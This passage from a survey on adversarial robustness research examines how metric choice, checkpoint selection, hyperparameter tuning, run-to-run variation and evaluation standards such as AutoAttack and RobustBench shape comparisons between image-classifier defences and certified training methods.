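The average of clean and robust accuracy, with weight w on clean accuracy and 1 − w on robust accuracy, is the accuracy to expect if a share w of the inputs arrive unaltered and an attacker alters the rest. Equal weights therefore correspond to a system where half the inputs are attacks. Few systems face that many, but a successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake, so the weight has to reflect both frequency and harm.

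*Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (2023) weights clean and robust accuracy equally when selecting every checkpoint. Its method, B-MTARD, trains a network to imitate two others, one accurate on clean images and one robust. The table gives some of its CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, with the harmonic mean added. RSLAD is an earlier method of the same family.

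| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Equal-weight mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-MTARD | 88.20% | 47.44% | 67.82% | 61.70% |
| RSLAD | 83.99% | 50.98% | 67.49% | 63.45% |
| TRADES | 83.00% | 49.03% | 66.02% | 61.64% |
| Plain adversarial training | 84.20% | 43.49% | 63.85% | 57.36% |
| No defence | 94.57% | 0% | 47.29% | 0% |

B-MTARD ranks first of ten methods on the equal-weight mean but seventh on AutoAttack accuracy. The rivals' checkpoints were chosen by the same mean, so some rivals might have had higher robust accuracy if their checkpoints had been chosen to maximise that instead.

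The equal-weight mean can also rank a network with no robustness above a robust one. On Tiny-ImageNet, an undefended network with 65.03% clean accuracy and 0% under AutoAttack scores 32.52%, almost the same as TRADES, which scores 32.56% with 48.45% and 16.66%. Fair-ARD has higher accuracy under AutoAttack than either, at 17.51%, but scores only 32.08%.

The harmonic mean avoids this, because it is zero if either accuracy is zero:

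$$H = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}\,\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{robust}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} + \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{robust}}}$$

*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) compares methods by H, the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy. H gives more weight to the lower of the two, which is nearly always robust accuracy. At 84% clean and 50% robust accuracy, one more point of robust accuracy raises H as much as (84/50)², or about 2.8, points of clean accuracy. RSLAD beats B-MTARD on this measure, and B-MTARD drops to fifth among the ten methods.

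A floor on clean accuracy avoids having to set an exchange rate. Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, set a budget b for the clean accuracy that adversarial training may cost, compared with ordinary training:

$$\max_h\; \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{robust}}(h) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}(h) > \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}(\text{ordinary training}) - b$$

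The search tuned two hyperparameters, the attack limit used in training and the share of attacked images in each batch. On SVHN, the best of 50 hyperparameter configurations without a budget had 40.0% robust accuracy and 70.9% clean accuracy. With a budget of 14 points, the search found a configuration with 38.3% robust accuracy and 85.6% clean accuracy. A search for robust accuracy alone would not have chosen this second configuration, which gained 14.7 points of clean accuracy for a loss of 1.7 points of robust accuracy.

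A floor on clean accuracy also has drawbacks. If it is very strict, a search may find no acceptable model, as happened in some of Duesterwald and colleagues' repeated searches. A floor of 85% also rejects a model at 84.9% and accepts one at 85.1%, although the standard error of a clean accuracy near 85% is about 1.1 points on 1,000 validation images. A model that barely meets the floor in validation may fall below it on the test set.

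### Why robust loss and robust accuracy can disagree

Robust accuracy measures only how often the network classifies attacked images correctly. Robust loss also depends on the probability the network assigns to the correct class, so a few very confident mistakes can outweigh many correct answers.

Suppose, in another invented example, that an early checkpoint classifies 52% of attacked images correctly, giving the correct class a probability of 60% on each of them and 25% on the rest. Its average cross-entropy is 0.93. A later checkpoint classifies 54% correctly, giving the correct class 90% on each of those and 5% on the rest, and its average cross-entropy is 1.43. Maximising accuracy selects the later checkpoint, while minimising cross-entropy selects the earlier one.

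This pattern is plausible in adversarial training because networks tend to become more confident late in a run. Rice and colleagues found that robust loss and robust error on test images both rise during robust overfitting. Both rules would therefore reject the end of such a run, but they may select different epochs. Selecting by loss can also choose a checkpoint from far too early in training. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) reports cases in intrusion detection where the first checkpoint evaluated had the lowest validation loss.

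Loss changes smoothly, while accuracy on 1,000 images moves in steps of 0.1 percentage points, so loss may help to distinguish neighbouring epochs of one run. It is less suitable for comparing defences, because dividing all the logits by a constant can lower the loss without changing any decisions. A defence that makes a network less confident could therefore achieve a lower robust loss without resisting any more attacks.

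### Worst-case accuracy over several attacks

A network trained against one kind of change often remains vulnerable to others. For a set of attacks 𝒜 and n images, worst-case accuracy counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\mathbf{1}\left[f(A(x_i))=y_i\right] \;\le\; \min_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\mathrm{Acc}_A$$

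The indicator 1[·] is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The inequality holds because different attacks can succeed on different images. If each of two attacks leaves 50% of images correctly classified, worst-case accuracy can be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

Average accuracy over several attacks is a less strict criterion than worst-case accuracy, since high accuracy against an easy attack can offset low accuracy against a hard one. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) compared 16 defences on both average and worst-case scores and found that each defence's accuracy fell sharply under some attacks.

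Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, state their selection rule clearly. They kept the epoch with the highest worst-case accuracy on validation images, counting only the attacks used in training. They compared five defences on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞ PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Worst case over all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
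| ℓ∞ PGD training | 80.8% | 47.3% | 17.4% | 16.9% |
| Average over attacks | 80.0% | 34.4% | 14.5% | 14.2% |
| Average with REx | 76.8% | 48.1% | 29.6% | 23.5% |
| MSD | 78.6% | 45.8% | 17.9% | 16.5% |
| MSD with REx | 77.4% | 48.3% | 20.9% | 19.6% |

The second defence minimises the average loss over clean images and three attacks. REx adds a penalty when the losses differ between attacks. MSD, from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), builds a single attack by choosing the most harmful of an ℓ∞, an ℓ2 and an ℓ1 step at each iteration. An ℓ1 constraint limits the total size of all the changes.

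As in the invented example, each rule leads to a different choice. ℓ∞ PGD training has the highest clean accuracy, MSD with REx has the highest ℓ∞ PGD accuracy by a small margin, and the average with REx has the highest worst-case accuracy. Compared with ℓ∞ PGD training, the average with REx is four points lower in clean accuracy and 6.6 points higher in worst-case accuracy.

Worst-case accuracy depends heavily on which attacks are in the set and how much each may change the input. The Carlini–Wagner attack in this study had no such limit, so it largely determined the worst-case result. A stronger version reduced the accuracy of all five networks to between 1.9% and 5.3%. Ibrahim and colleagues left it out of the worst case because it would have brought every score close to zero.

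The choice of attacks also affects comparisons between defences. When each defence was evaluated on the attacks used in its own training, MSD with REx had a worst-case accuracy of 48.2% and the average with REx had 29.2%. These figures aren't comparable, because only the average with REx was trained against the Carlini–Wagner attack. Researchers can use validation on the training attacks to choose a checkpoint within one method, but they need to use the same attacks for both methods when choosing between them.

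### Tuning for transfer and query attacks

Attackers can differ in what they know as well as in what they may change. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) studies two kinds of attacker that cannot see inside the target network. A transfer attacker trains substitute networks and builds adversarial images against them, hoping the images also fool the target. A query attacker sends altered images to the target and adjusts them according to its outputs. In the experiments, the transfer attacker had ten substitutes and the query attacker used Square Attack with 500 queries. Each attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

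Zimmer and Karame gave the target networks ordinary training, without adversarial examples, and varied the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the momentum (how much of one update carries over to the next) and the batch size. Lowering the first three or enlarging the batches tended to help against transfer attacks. Lower momentum also tended to help against query attacks, as did a higher learning rate, stronger weight decay and smaller batches, although some of these effects were small.

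They argue that a high learning rate makes the loss vary more smoothly with the input, so a query attacker needs a larger change to fool the network. But the substitute networks are usually smooth too, so images built against them transfer more easily to a smooth target. A lower learning rate produces a less smooth network, whose gradients differ more from those of the substitutes.

The first three rows below follow from their results for a single ResNet-18 when only the learning rate varies. The last row comes from their joint search over all four settings.

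| Quantity maximised | Learning rate selected | Clean | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy or query accuracy | 0.08 | 95% | 0% | 29% |
| Transfer accuracy | 0.0002 | 84% | 49% | 15% |
| Lower of transfer and query accuracy | 0.0008 | 87% | 39% | 21% |
| Joint search | 0.129 | 87% | 51% | 30% |

The joint search maximised two objectives, clean accuracy and the lower of the two robust accuracies. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the better candidates, tried 100 configurations. It produced a Pareto front, the set of configurations that no other beats on both objectives. From this set, Zimmer and Karame chose the most robust configuration whose clean accuracy was at most five points below that of a single-network baseline.

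The chosen configuration kept a high learning rate, cut the weight decay from the default 0.0005 to about 0.00002, and raised the batch size from 128 to 1,024. The lower weight decay fits the results for changing weight decay alone, where lowering it to 0.000004 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 0% to 41% and reduced accuracy under the query attack only from 28% to 26%. Tuning several settings together thus gave a better compromise between the two attacks than tuning the learning rate alone.

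Joint tuning raised accuracy under the transfer attack by 43 points and under the query attack by two, and lowered clean accuracy by five, compared with the average of the configurations tried by varying one setting at a time. That average includes some extreme settings, so it is a weaker baseline than a well-chosen configuration. For a group of five networks trained on separate parts of the data, joint tuning reached 62% accuracy under the transfer attack and 44% under the query attack, with 87% clean accuracy.

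Zimmer and Karame held out 20% of the training data for validation but attacked test images, and they don't make clear which images the search used. If it used the test images, choosing among 100 configurations could explain the two-point gain for the single network, though not the 43-point one. Adversarial training was also more robust than their tuned single network, by 18 points under the transfer attack and 38 under the query attack, though its clean accuracy was one point lower. Its disadvantage is that it takes a lot of compute, by their account up to 40 GPU hours per model.

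### Validating with the attack used for testing

Whether validation should use the same attack as the final test depends on what the study claims. If it claims robustness under a stated threat model, such as ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, the final attack is the most relevant one to use in validation. Validating with a different attack risks selecting a model that is less robust to the final one. Using the same attack for both doesn't leak information about the test images, as long as the validation images are separate.

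Ibrahim and colleagues argue that researchers testing a defence against unforeseen attacks must not use those attacks to select a model, because they stand in for attacks invented after the defence. If researchers choose the checkpoint that best resists such an attack, the result no longer shows how well the defence handles attacks that nobody foresaw.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested against two attacks that had not influenced training or the choice of epoch, one that shifts an image's colours and one that slightly warps its shape. The average with REx had 63.5% accuracy under the first and 31.8% under the second, compared with 50.5% and 12.1% for ℓ∞ PGD training. Both the training methods and the attacks used for selection differed, so these figures do not show how much the selection rule contributed. In one exception to their procedure, when two learning-rate schedules scored almost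 equally in validation, they tried both on the test set and kept the better one, although they report only minor differences.

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for models that predict sensor readings. It scores every model on eight kinds of sensor fault and keeps these out of training and model selection. Methods that need faults to train on can use seven related kinds instead. PGD training was among the best methods where faults that distort readings did the most damage, but training on simulated faults was best on a traffic dataset where missing or frozen readings did the most damage.

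The same precaution can apply to any measurement meant to be independent. Jung and Szyller, for example, did not use the measurements from their deliberately mislabelled images to select checkpoints. Researchers who want to make both kinds of claim can select with the attack that defines their threat model and hold back at least one different attack until every choice is final.

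## Hyperparameters, tuning effort and fair comparison

Researchers choose hyperparameters the same way they choose checkpoints, by comparing validation scores. The developers of a new defence may try dozens of settings and keep the best. They often run the baseline only once, at settings from an earlier paper, or copy its published result. Part of the new defence's lead then comes from the search rather than the method.

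Suppose two methods are equally good, and the true robust accuracy of each varies with its settings around an average of 50%, with a standard deviation of one point. If the new method uses the best of 20 settings and the baseline uses an average one, the new method will lead by about 1.9 points. The lead would persist on new test images because the tuned network really is more accurate, but the same search would have improved the baseline just as much.

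### Settings inherited from earlier papers

Pang and colleagues listed the settings that 21 papers on adversarial training used for CIFAR-10. The initial learning rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.3, the batch size from 32 to 256 images and the training length from 30 to 300 epochs. Eight papers used a weight decay of 0.0005, nine used 0.0002 and four used 0.0001. Only two used early stopping.

Weight decay, the penalty on large parameters, looks like a minor detail, but Pang and colleagues found that it had a large effect on plain adversarial training of a 34-layer Wide ResNet:

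| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

AutoAttack accuracy rose by 5.8 points from the smallest weight decay to the largest, while clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points. Anyone who tuned weight decay by clean accuracy would have missed the effect. A study that trained its new defence with a weight decay of 0.0005 and copied a baseline result obtained at 0.0002 would start with a lead of 3.5 points.

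With a smaller weight decay, the network learned faster at first but began to overfit earlier. Lowering the learning rate before overfitting set in did not change the ranking of the three values, and 0.0005 was still the best.

The best value of one setting can depend on another. Most of the experiments used ReLU, the standard activation function, which replaces negative values inside the network with zero. With some alternatives to ReLU, a weight decay of 0.0005 gave much worse results, so Pang and colleagues used 0.00005 instead. Batch size and learning rate also interact. With 512 images per batch, raising the learning rate from the default of 0.1 to 0.4 increased PGD-10 accuracy from 50.17% to 55.49%.

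A change of settings does not help every method equally. Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 3.5 points of AutoAttack accuracy to plain adversarial training, but only 1.1 points to the fast single-step method of Wong and colleagues. The fast method trails by 5.7 points at the lower value and 8.1 at the higher one. Someone who wanted to show that fast training gives up little robustness would have a stronger case at 0.0002, even though both methods would have the same weight decay.

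### Does TRADES beat plain adversarial training?

TRADES at first seemed to improve substantially on plain adversarial training. Three later studies differ on how much of the improvement comes from the method itself.

Rice and colleagues obtained a robust error of 43.2% from early-stopped PGD training and compared it with the 43.4% reported for TRADES. When they ran TRADES themselves, its robust error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end of training. They used early stopping for both methods, but weight decay was 0.0002 for TRADES and 0.0005 for PGD training. The training attacks also started from different random distributions and used batch normalisation differently.

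Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance, which come from the current batch in training mode and from running averages in evaluation mode. Rice and colleagues generated their training attacks in training mode, while TRADES used evaluation mode. Pang and colleagues found that differences in training settings, including this one, could change robust accuracy by about five points. Their detailed results suggest that weight decay caused most of the change. On six architectures, switching to evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points but changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points in either direction.

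They also retrained TRADES at several settings, so their results allow a comparison under AutoAttack with the same network and attack limit:

| Settings | Plain training | TRADES | Lead of TRADES in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 0.0005, training mode | 52.19% | 53.83% | 1.64 |
| Both at 0.0005, evaluation mode | 51.93% | 53.80% | 1.87 |
| Both at 0.0002, training mode | 48.72% | 50.94% | 2.22 |
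| Plain at 0.0005 in training mode, TRADES at 0.0002 in evaluation mode | 52.19% | 51.54% | −0.65 |
| Plain at 0.0002 in training mode, TRADES at 0.0005 in evaluation mode | 48.72% | 53.80% | 5.08 |

With matched settings, TRADES leads by about two points. In the fourth row, plain training uses the weight decay and batch-normalisation mode of Rice and colleagues, while TRADES uses those of its original code, and plain training is slightly ahead. The settings in the last row favour TRADES, which leads by five points. On a network twice as wide, TRADES leads by between 0.96 and 2.15 points at matched settings. Most of these figures come from single runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

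Gowal and colleagues held more of the procedure fixed when they compared TRADES with plain adversarial training. Both methods used the same 28-layer Wide ResNet, a weight decay of 0.0005, 200 epochs of training, separate validation images and the same strong final attacks. TRADES reached a robust accuracy of 51.91%, against an average of 50.80% over ten runs of plain adversarial training. With 500,000 extra photographs, TRADES reached 59.45% and plain adversarial training 58.41%. The TRADES results come from the better of two runs, but the standard deviation between runs was about a quarter of a point, so picking the better run explains little of the one-point lead.

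They also tuned the attack limit used during training, which is usually left untuned in plain adversarial training. When they raised it from 8/255 to 9.6/255 and still tested at 8/255, robust accuracy rose to 51.81%, almost level with TRADES. Clean accuracy was 83.60%, compared with 82.74% for TRADES. With the extra photographs, the larger limit gave a robust accuracy of 58.77%, 0.68 points behind TRADES. TRADES did not gain as much from a larger limit, possibly because it already trades clean accuracy for robustness.

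The three studies support a modest advantage for TRADES. Rice and colleagues showed that early stopping and better settings bring plain training up to the published TRADES result. At equal settings and under strong attacks, TRADES is one to two points more robust, but its clean accuracy is about two points lower. Without extra data, plain training with a larger attack limit gives about the same trade-off. The advantage may also be smaller in other setups. In Yang and colleagues' later comparison, TRADES led by only 0.33 points under AutoAttack.

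### Variation between runs

Two runs with identical settings produce different networks, because the initial parameters, the order of the images and the starting points of the attack are random. Over Gowal and colleagues' ten runs of plain adversarial training, the standard deviation was 0.23 points for robust accuracy and 1.20 points for clean accuracy. With a standard deviation of 0.23 points, single runs of two equally good methods would differ in robust accuracy by half a point or more about one time in eight.

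Keeping the best of several runs lets this variation favor whichever method gets more runs. Some of the clearest evidence that researchers do this comes from certified training, which produces networks whose robustness can be proved by a program called a verifier. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) state in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark for such methods, that the published results they compare against are the best of three seeds. In their own runs, the standard deviation of certified accuracy (the share of test images for which the verifier proves robustness) was as high as 0.68 points.

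The table shows how much better, on average, the best of several runs scores than a single run of an equally good method, for both standard deviations. The last column gives the probability that the best run beats the single run.

| Runs to choose from | Advantage in points, standard deviation 0.23 | Advantage in points, standard deviation 0.68 | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
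| 2 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 91% |

The advantage is small for ordinary adversarial training, but a developer who keeps the best of ten runs will beat a single run of an equally good baseline ten times out of eleven. The table assumes that researchers choose by the accuracy they report. Choosing by accuracy on a small validation set gives less of an advantage, because the run with the highest validation score is often not the best one.

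Using one fixed seed doesn't solve the problem, because the search can find settings that happen to work well with that seed. Mao and colleagues used the same seed for all their main experiments and then measured averages over three seeds. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 2/255, the main result was above the average for four of six methods, by as much as 0.67 points. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, also repeated their best configurations with three seeds and found that some that had looked optimal were worse on average than others. They therefore treat a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they observed.

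In a fair comparison, researchers run every method the same number of times and report the mean and standard deviation. They can still publish the best network, as long as they select the baseline network the same way.

### Tuning with cheaper training

Many studies don't tune their baselines because each trial requires a complete training run. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, studied how much tuning helps and how to reduce the computation it requires. They tested 19,208 configurations on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, a ResNet-18 for SVHN and a small network for CIFAR-10, which took about 50,000 GPU hours.

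In one study, researchers trained models on ordinary images and then on adversarial ones, and tested whether the learning rate, momentum and batch size should be the same in both phases. Allowing different values increased the number of configurations from 320 to 2,560. On average, it reduced the best configuration's clean error by 9%, or its adversarial error by 5% when they optimised for that instead. These reductions are relative, so a 5% reduction would lower an adversarial error of 50% to 47.5%.

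Mendes and colleagues also report reductions of up to 80% in clean error and 43% in adversarial error. Those figures cover any settings in the ordinary phase, including poor ones, so they show how much separate tuning can make up for poor initial settings. The average reductions are a better guide to what a careful search gains. Even these may be partly luck, because the larger search includes all 320 shared configurations and so can never do worse than the smaller one. The runs lasted only 16 epochs, so the benefit may differ in the much longer runs common in robustness research.

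The largest improvements came from lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase. Mendes and colleagues suggest that a network already able to classify ordinary images needs only small adjustments to resist attacks. A study that tunes the phases separately for its own method but uses shared settings across phases for the baseline would give its own method an advantage.

To reduce the compute needed for tuning, they tried ranking configurations by training with weaker attacks. For each configuration, they compared the errors after training with PGD-20 with those after training with PGD-10, PGD-5 or single-step FGSM. On ImageNet, the correlation was above 0.95 for all three. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, it was always above 0.8 for PGD-5 and PGD-10, and usually above 0.9. FGSM was less reliable. Its correlation stayed above 0.9 on CIFAR-10 but was about 0.7 on SVHN at a limit of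 4/255, and it fell as low as 0.53 at the larger limit. Catastrophic overfitting probably explains much of the weaker correlation, since the error of a collapsed FGSM run is a poor guide to how the same settings would work with PGD.

On ImageNet, the median training time was 28% shorter with PGD-10 than with PGD-20, 42% shorter with PGD-5 and 54% shorter with FGSM. Mendes and colleagues then let a search algorithm choose both the number of attack steps and the number of epochs for each trial. Compared with a search that could vary only the epochs, it found equally good settings 2.1 times as fast on SVHN and 1.28 times as fast on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it took 22 hours instead of 32.

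A high correlation over all configurations doesn't guarantee a good choice among the best few, because configurations that clearly fail can account for much of the correlation. Researchers can reduce this risk by using low-compute training to discard poor settings and full training to compare the rest.

Shortened trials can also put one method at a disadvantage. Brooks and colleagues compared two defences that move the decision boundary away from training images, DyART and a simpler one. For the simpler defence, they searched over learning rates, batch sizes and four values of the weight on the loss term that moves the boundary. For DyART, they tried 15 combinations of learning rate and batch size, ranked them after 25 epochs of ordinary training and only three with the DyART loss, and then trained the best ten in full. They copied DyART's other settings from its original paper, although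 they used a different network.

DyART still won by a wide margin under AutoAttack, so the unequal tuning cannot explain its lead and, if anything, reduced it. The search for the simpler defence was also flawed, because the best of its four weights was 25, the largest tried, and a larger one might have worked better. In a related version of that defence, raising the weight from 25 to 1,000 nearly doubled accuracy under AutoAttack's version of PGD, but accuracy under the full AutoAttack stayed near zero.

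### Retuned baselines in certified training

The most extensive retuning studies concern certified training. Its results are easier to compare than accuracy under attack, because a proof of robustness doesn't depend on whether an attack missed an adversarial example. But verifiers have time limits, and papers often copy older results obtained with a different verifier or time limit.

The oldest method in these studies is interval bound propagation (IBP). It calculates lower and upper limits for each value in the network over all permitted changes to the input, then trains the network on the worst output these limits allow. CROWN-IBP calculates tighter limits for the final output. Newer methods combine IBP with PGD. For example, MTL-IBP minimises a weighted sum of the IBP loss and the loss on PGD images.

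Mao and colleagues reimplemented six certified training methods with a common network and verifier and tuned each one. On the MNIST handwritten digits, with perturbations limited to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, IBP's published certified accuracy was 93.10% and the best newer result was 93.62%. After retuning, the figures were 93.80% and 93.95%. In relative terms, IBP's certified error was 8.15% higher than the best newer method's before retuning and 2.48% higher afterward. Over three seeds, IBP averaged 93.82% and TAPS, the best of the newer methods, averaged 93.90%, with standard deviations of about 0.1, so the remaining lead could easily be due to chance.

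Mao and colleagues also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, so not all the improvement comes from tuning. In the IBP example, their code gave 93.18% with the published settings and 93.80% after tuning, which suggests that tuning mattered more. They caution that the two effects can't be fully separated, because the corrections let them tune a setting that had to stay fixed in earlier code.

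Kaulen and colleagues searched more widely, giving every method three searches of 100 trials each and including settings that earlier studies had left fixed, such as the optimiser. They also looked for a range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy instead of a single best configuration. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Its results from Kaulen and colleagues are for the configurations they list for comparison with *CTBENCH*.

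| Source of the results | CROWN-IBP, clean | CROWN-IBP, certified | MTL-IBP, clean | MTL-IBP, certified | Certified lead of MTL-IBP in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original papers | 71.52% | 53.97% | 80.11% | 63.24% | 9.27 |
| Mao and colleagues | 67.60% | 57.11% | 78.82% | 64.41% | 7.30 |
| Kaulen and colleagues | 76.33% | 60.94% | 79.87% | 64.54% | 3.60 |

The older method's certified accuracy rose by seven points over the original result and the newer method's by 1.3, so the newer method lost well over half of its published lead. One reason is that later papers had dropped the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the certified one that was part of the original training procedure. Kaulen and colleagues found that this shift was crucial for IBP and CROWN-IBP.

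After retuning, IBP and MTL-IBP had almost equal certified accuracy at 8/255 (35.35% and 35.27% in two of the listed configurations), although MTL-IBP's clean accuracy was about three points higher. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, retuning did not shrink MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy, which was 8.2 points in the published results and about nine points in Kaulen and colleagues' results.

These searches also needed a proxy. A complete verifier keeps searching until it finds a proof or a counterexample, so it is too slow to run on every trial. Kaulen and colleagues instead ranked trials with faster verifiers that miss some valid proofs. Among the configurations they later checked with a complete verifier, the rank correlation between the fast and complete verifiers' scores averaged 0.76 over twelve combinations of method, dataset and perturbation limit. It was lowest, at 0.33, for MTL-IBP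 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

A fast verifier can be much more misleading when researchers compare methods. In Mao and colleagues' results for the same dataset and limit, MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy of six methods with a complete verifier (64.41%) but the lowest with a fast one (23.31%). IBP scores 55.99% with the complete verifier and 54.57% with the fast one. Choosing a method by the fast verifier would therefore favour networks that are easy to verify, just as choosing by PGD favours networks that are hard for PGD to attack.

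Both studies tuned on the test images, as is common in certified training. Kaulen and colleagues then repeated their CIFAR-10 searches, using a fifth of the training images as a validation set instead. Every method did worse at 2/255 than when tuned on the test images, and almost every result was worse at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier papers substantially overstated performance. But if the networks in the repeated searches trained only on the remaining 80% of the images, the smaller training set would account for part of the difference.

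### Three rules for a fair comparison

Researchers can give all methods the same settings, give them the same tuning budget, or compare each method at its best, depending on the question they want to answer.

| Rule | Question it answers | Methods it can favour |
|---|---|---|
| Identical settings | Does changing only the method improve the result? | Those that the shared settings happen to suit |
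| Equal tuning budgets | Which method does best after the same amount of search? | Those with few settings or well-chosen search ranges |
| Each method at its best | What is the highest accuracy each method has reached? | Those that researchers have tuned most |

Using the same settings for every method takes the least compute. Pan and Yao did this in their benchmark of fast training, with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and batch size throughout. A new method's lead is convincing if researchers tuned the shared settings for the baseline, since those settings favour the baseline, but it may mean little if they tuned them for the new method. Settings specific to one method still need tuning, and some methods work badly at shared values, such as the activation functions that needed a tenth of the usual weight decay.

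A claim that one method beats another is usually better supported when both have the same tuning budget. *PIDSMaker* (2026), a framework for testing intrusion detection systems, recommends tuning every system, including the baselines, with the same protocol, and supplies a predefined search for each. Researchers must also decide whether to equalize trials or compute. In Mao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one training run took about 12,000 seconds with IBP and 110,000 with TAPS. At those speeds, 300 trials would take about 1,000 GPU hours for IBP and 9,200 for TAPS. With equal compute, IBP would get about nine times as many trials as TAPS.

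Search ranges also matter, since no number of trials will find a good value outside them. Developers are likely to choose better ranges for their own method than for the baselines because they know it well. Including every value that earlier papers used, as Kaulen and colleagues did, at least gives the baseline a chance to match its published result.

Comparing each method at its best is useful for finding the most robust network available, but it is a poor test of a new idea because the result depends on which methods were tuned most recently. Pang and colleagues changed the weight decay of TRADES from 0.0002 to 0.0005, and their retrained networks beat the best results then in AutoAttack's public ranking, including those of newer methods.

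Even when all methods get the same tuning budget, the size of that budget can change which one wins. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes earlier studies in which the ranking of optimisers changed with the number of tuning trials and the choice of settings to tune. In Kaulen and colleagues' searches, results were often good after 50 trials but kept improving up to the full 100. Researchers can show whether the budget matters by reporting each method's best configuration after 10, 25, 50 and 100 trials. This needs no extra training if they record the validation scores in the order the trials ran.

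## Standards for the final evaluation, and what they leave open

After researchers tune and select a model, they run a final evaluation to measure the accuracy they report for it. The main standards for this evaluation are a checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 and the rules of the public benchmark RobustBench. Both protect well against attacks that are too weak, but they largely let researchers decide how to choose their model and how to tune the models they compare it with.

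### A checklist of common mistakes

Carlini and colleagues compiled their checklist because other researchers had quickly broken most published defences. Each item would have exposed a flaw in several evaluations that later failed. They warn that passing every check proves little, since a useless defence could do so, and some of the strongest defences of the time did not. The checks that matter most for comparing defences are:

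- Confirm that an attack with many steps succeeds more often than one with a single step, and that a larger limit on the changes helps the attacker.
- Plot the attack's success against the limit until it reaches 100%. With changes of 128 levels, an attacker can turn every CIFAR-10 image into the same grey square, so accuracy above 10% at that limit means the attack is failing.
- Double the number of steps and confirm that the attack does not succeed more often.
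- Try an attack without gradients and a transfer attack. Both should succeed less often than attacks that use the model's gradients, and if they don't, the model is probably masking its gradients.
- Combine the results of different attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does.
- Explain any disagreement with earlier results, and make sure that nobody has already broken the defence used as a baseline.
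- Release the code and the exact network evaluated. The researchers who tested the 2018 conference defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

No item on the list covers how researchers chose the checkpoint or how much they tuned the baseline. The item on earlier work comes closest, but a baseline that no attack has broken can still be badly tuned.

The most important demand is for adaptive attacks. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without them "of very limited utility", because researchers developed the existing attacks and their default settings against existing defences. They want developers to ask why a new defence might stop these attacks, then change the loss or design a new attack to suit. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that attempting an adaptive evaluation is not always enough.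 Croce and colleagues relate that the developers of several defences had attempted one, but new adaptive attacks still broke many of those defences.

Many groups have attacked the original networks of Mądry and colleagues, and the accuracies measured by the best two attacks on their CIFAR-10 network differ by only 0.03 points, so its measured accuracy is probably close to the true value. Often only the developers of a new defence have attacked it, so its measured accuracy may be much too high. Comparing the two can therefore favour the new defence, even if both numbers come from the same attack.

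### How RobustBench works

An earlier site, RobustML, collected defences and relied on volunteers to attack them. According to Croce and colleagues, this happened too rarely to give a full picture of the field. Their benchmark starts with the same attacks for everyone and adds volunteers' results:

1. The maintainers fix the threat model. The attacker knows the whole network and may change each colour value by 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, or by 4/255 on ImageNet. A separate ranking limits the Euclidean length of the change to 0.5.
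2. They exclude three kinds of defence that standard attacks cannot test reliably.
3. They run AutoAttack on the submitted network themselves, independently of its authors.
4. If any other attack finds a lower accuracy, they enter it in an extra column for the best known robust accuracy. For the top three CIFAR-10 entries in 2021, the extra column was between 0.01 and 0.06 points lower.

The first excluded group is models whose gradients are zero. For example, if a network starts by rounding its inputs to a few levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Attacks that don't use gradients still work on such a network, but less well.

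The second group has random forward passes. A network that adds fresh noise on each pass may classify the same image correctly once and wrongly the next time, so robust accuracy needs a different definition. The noise also disturbs the attack's gradient estimates.

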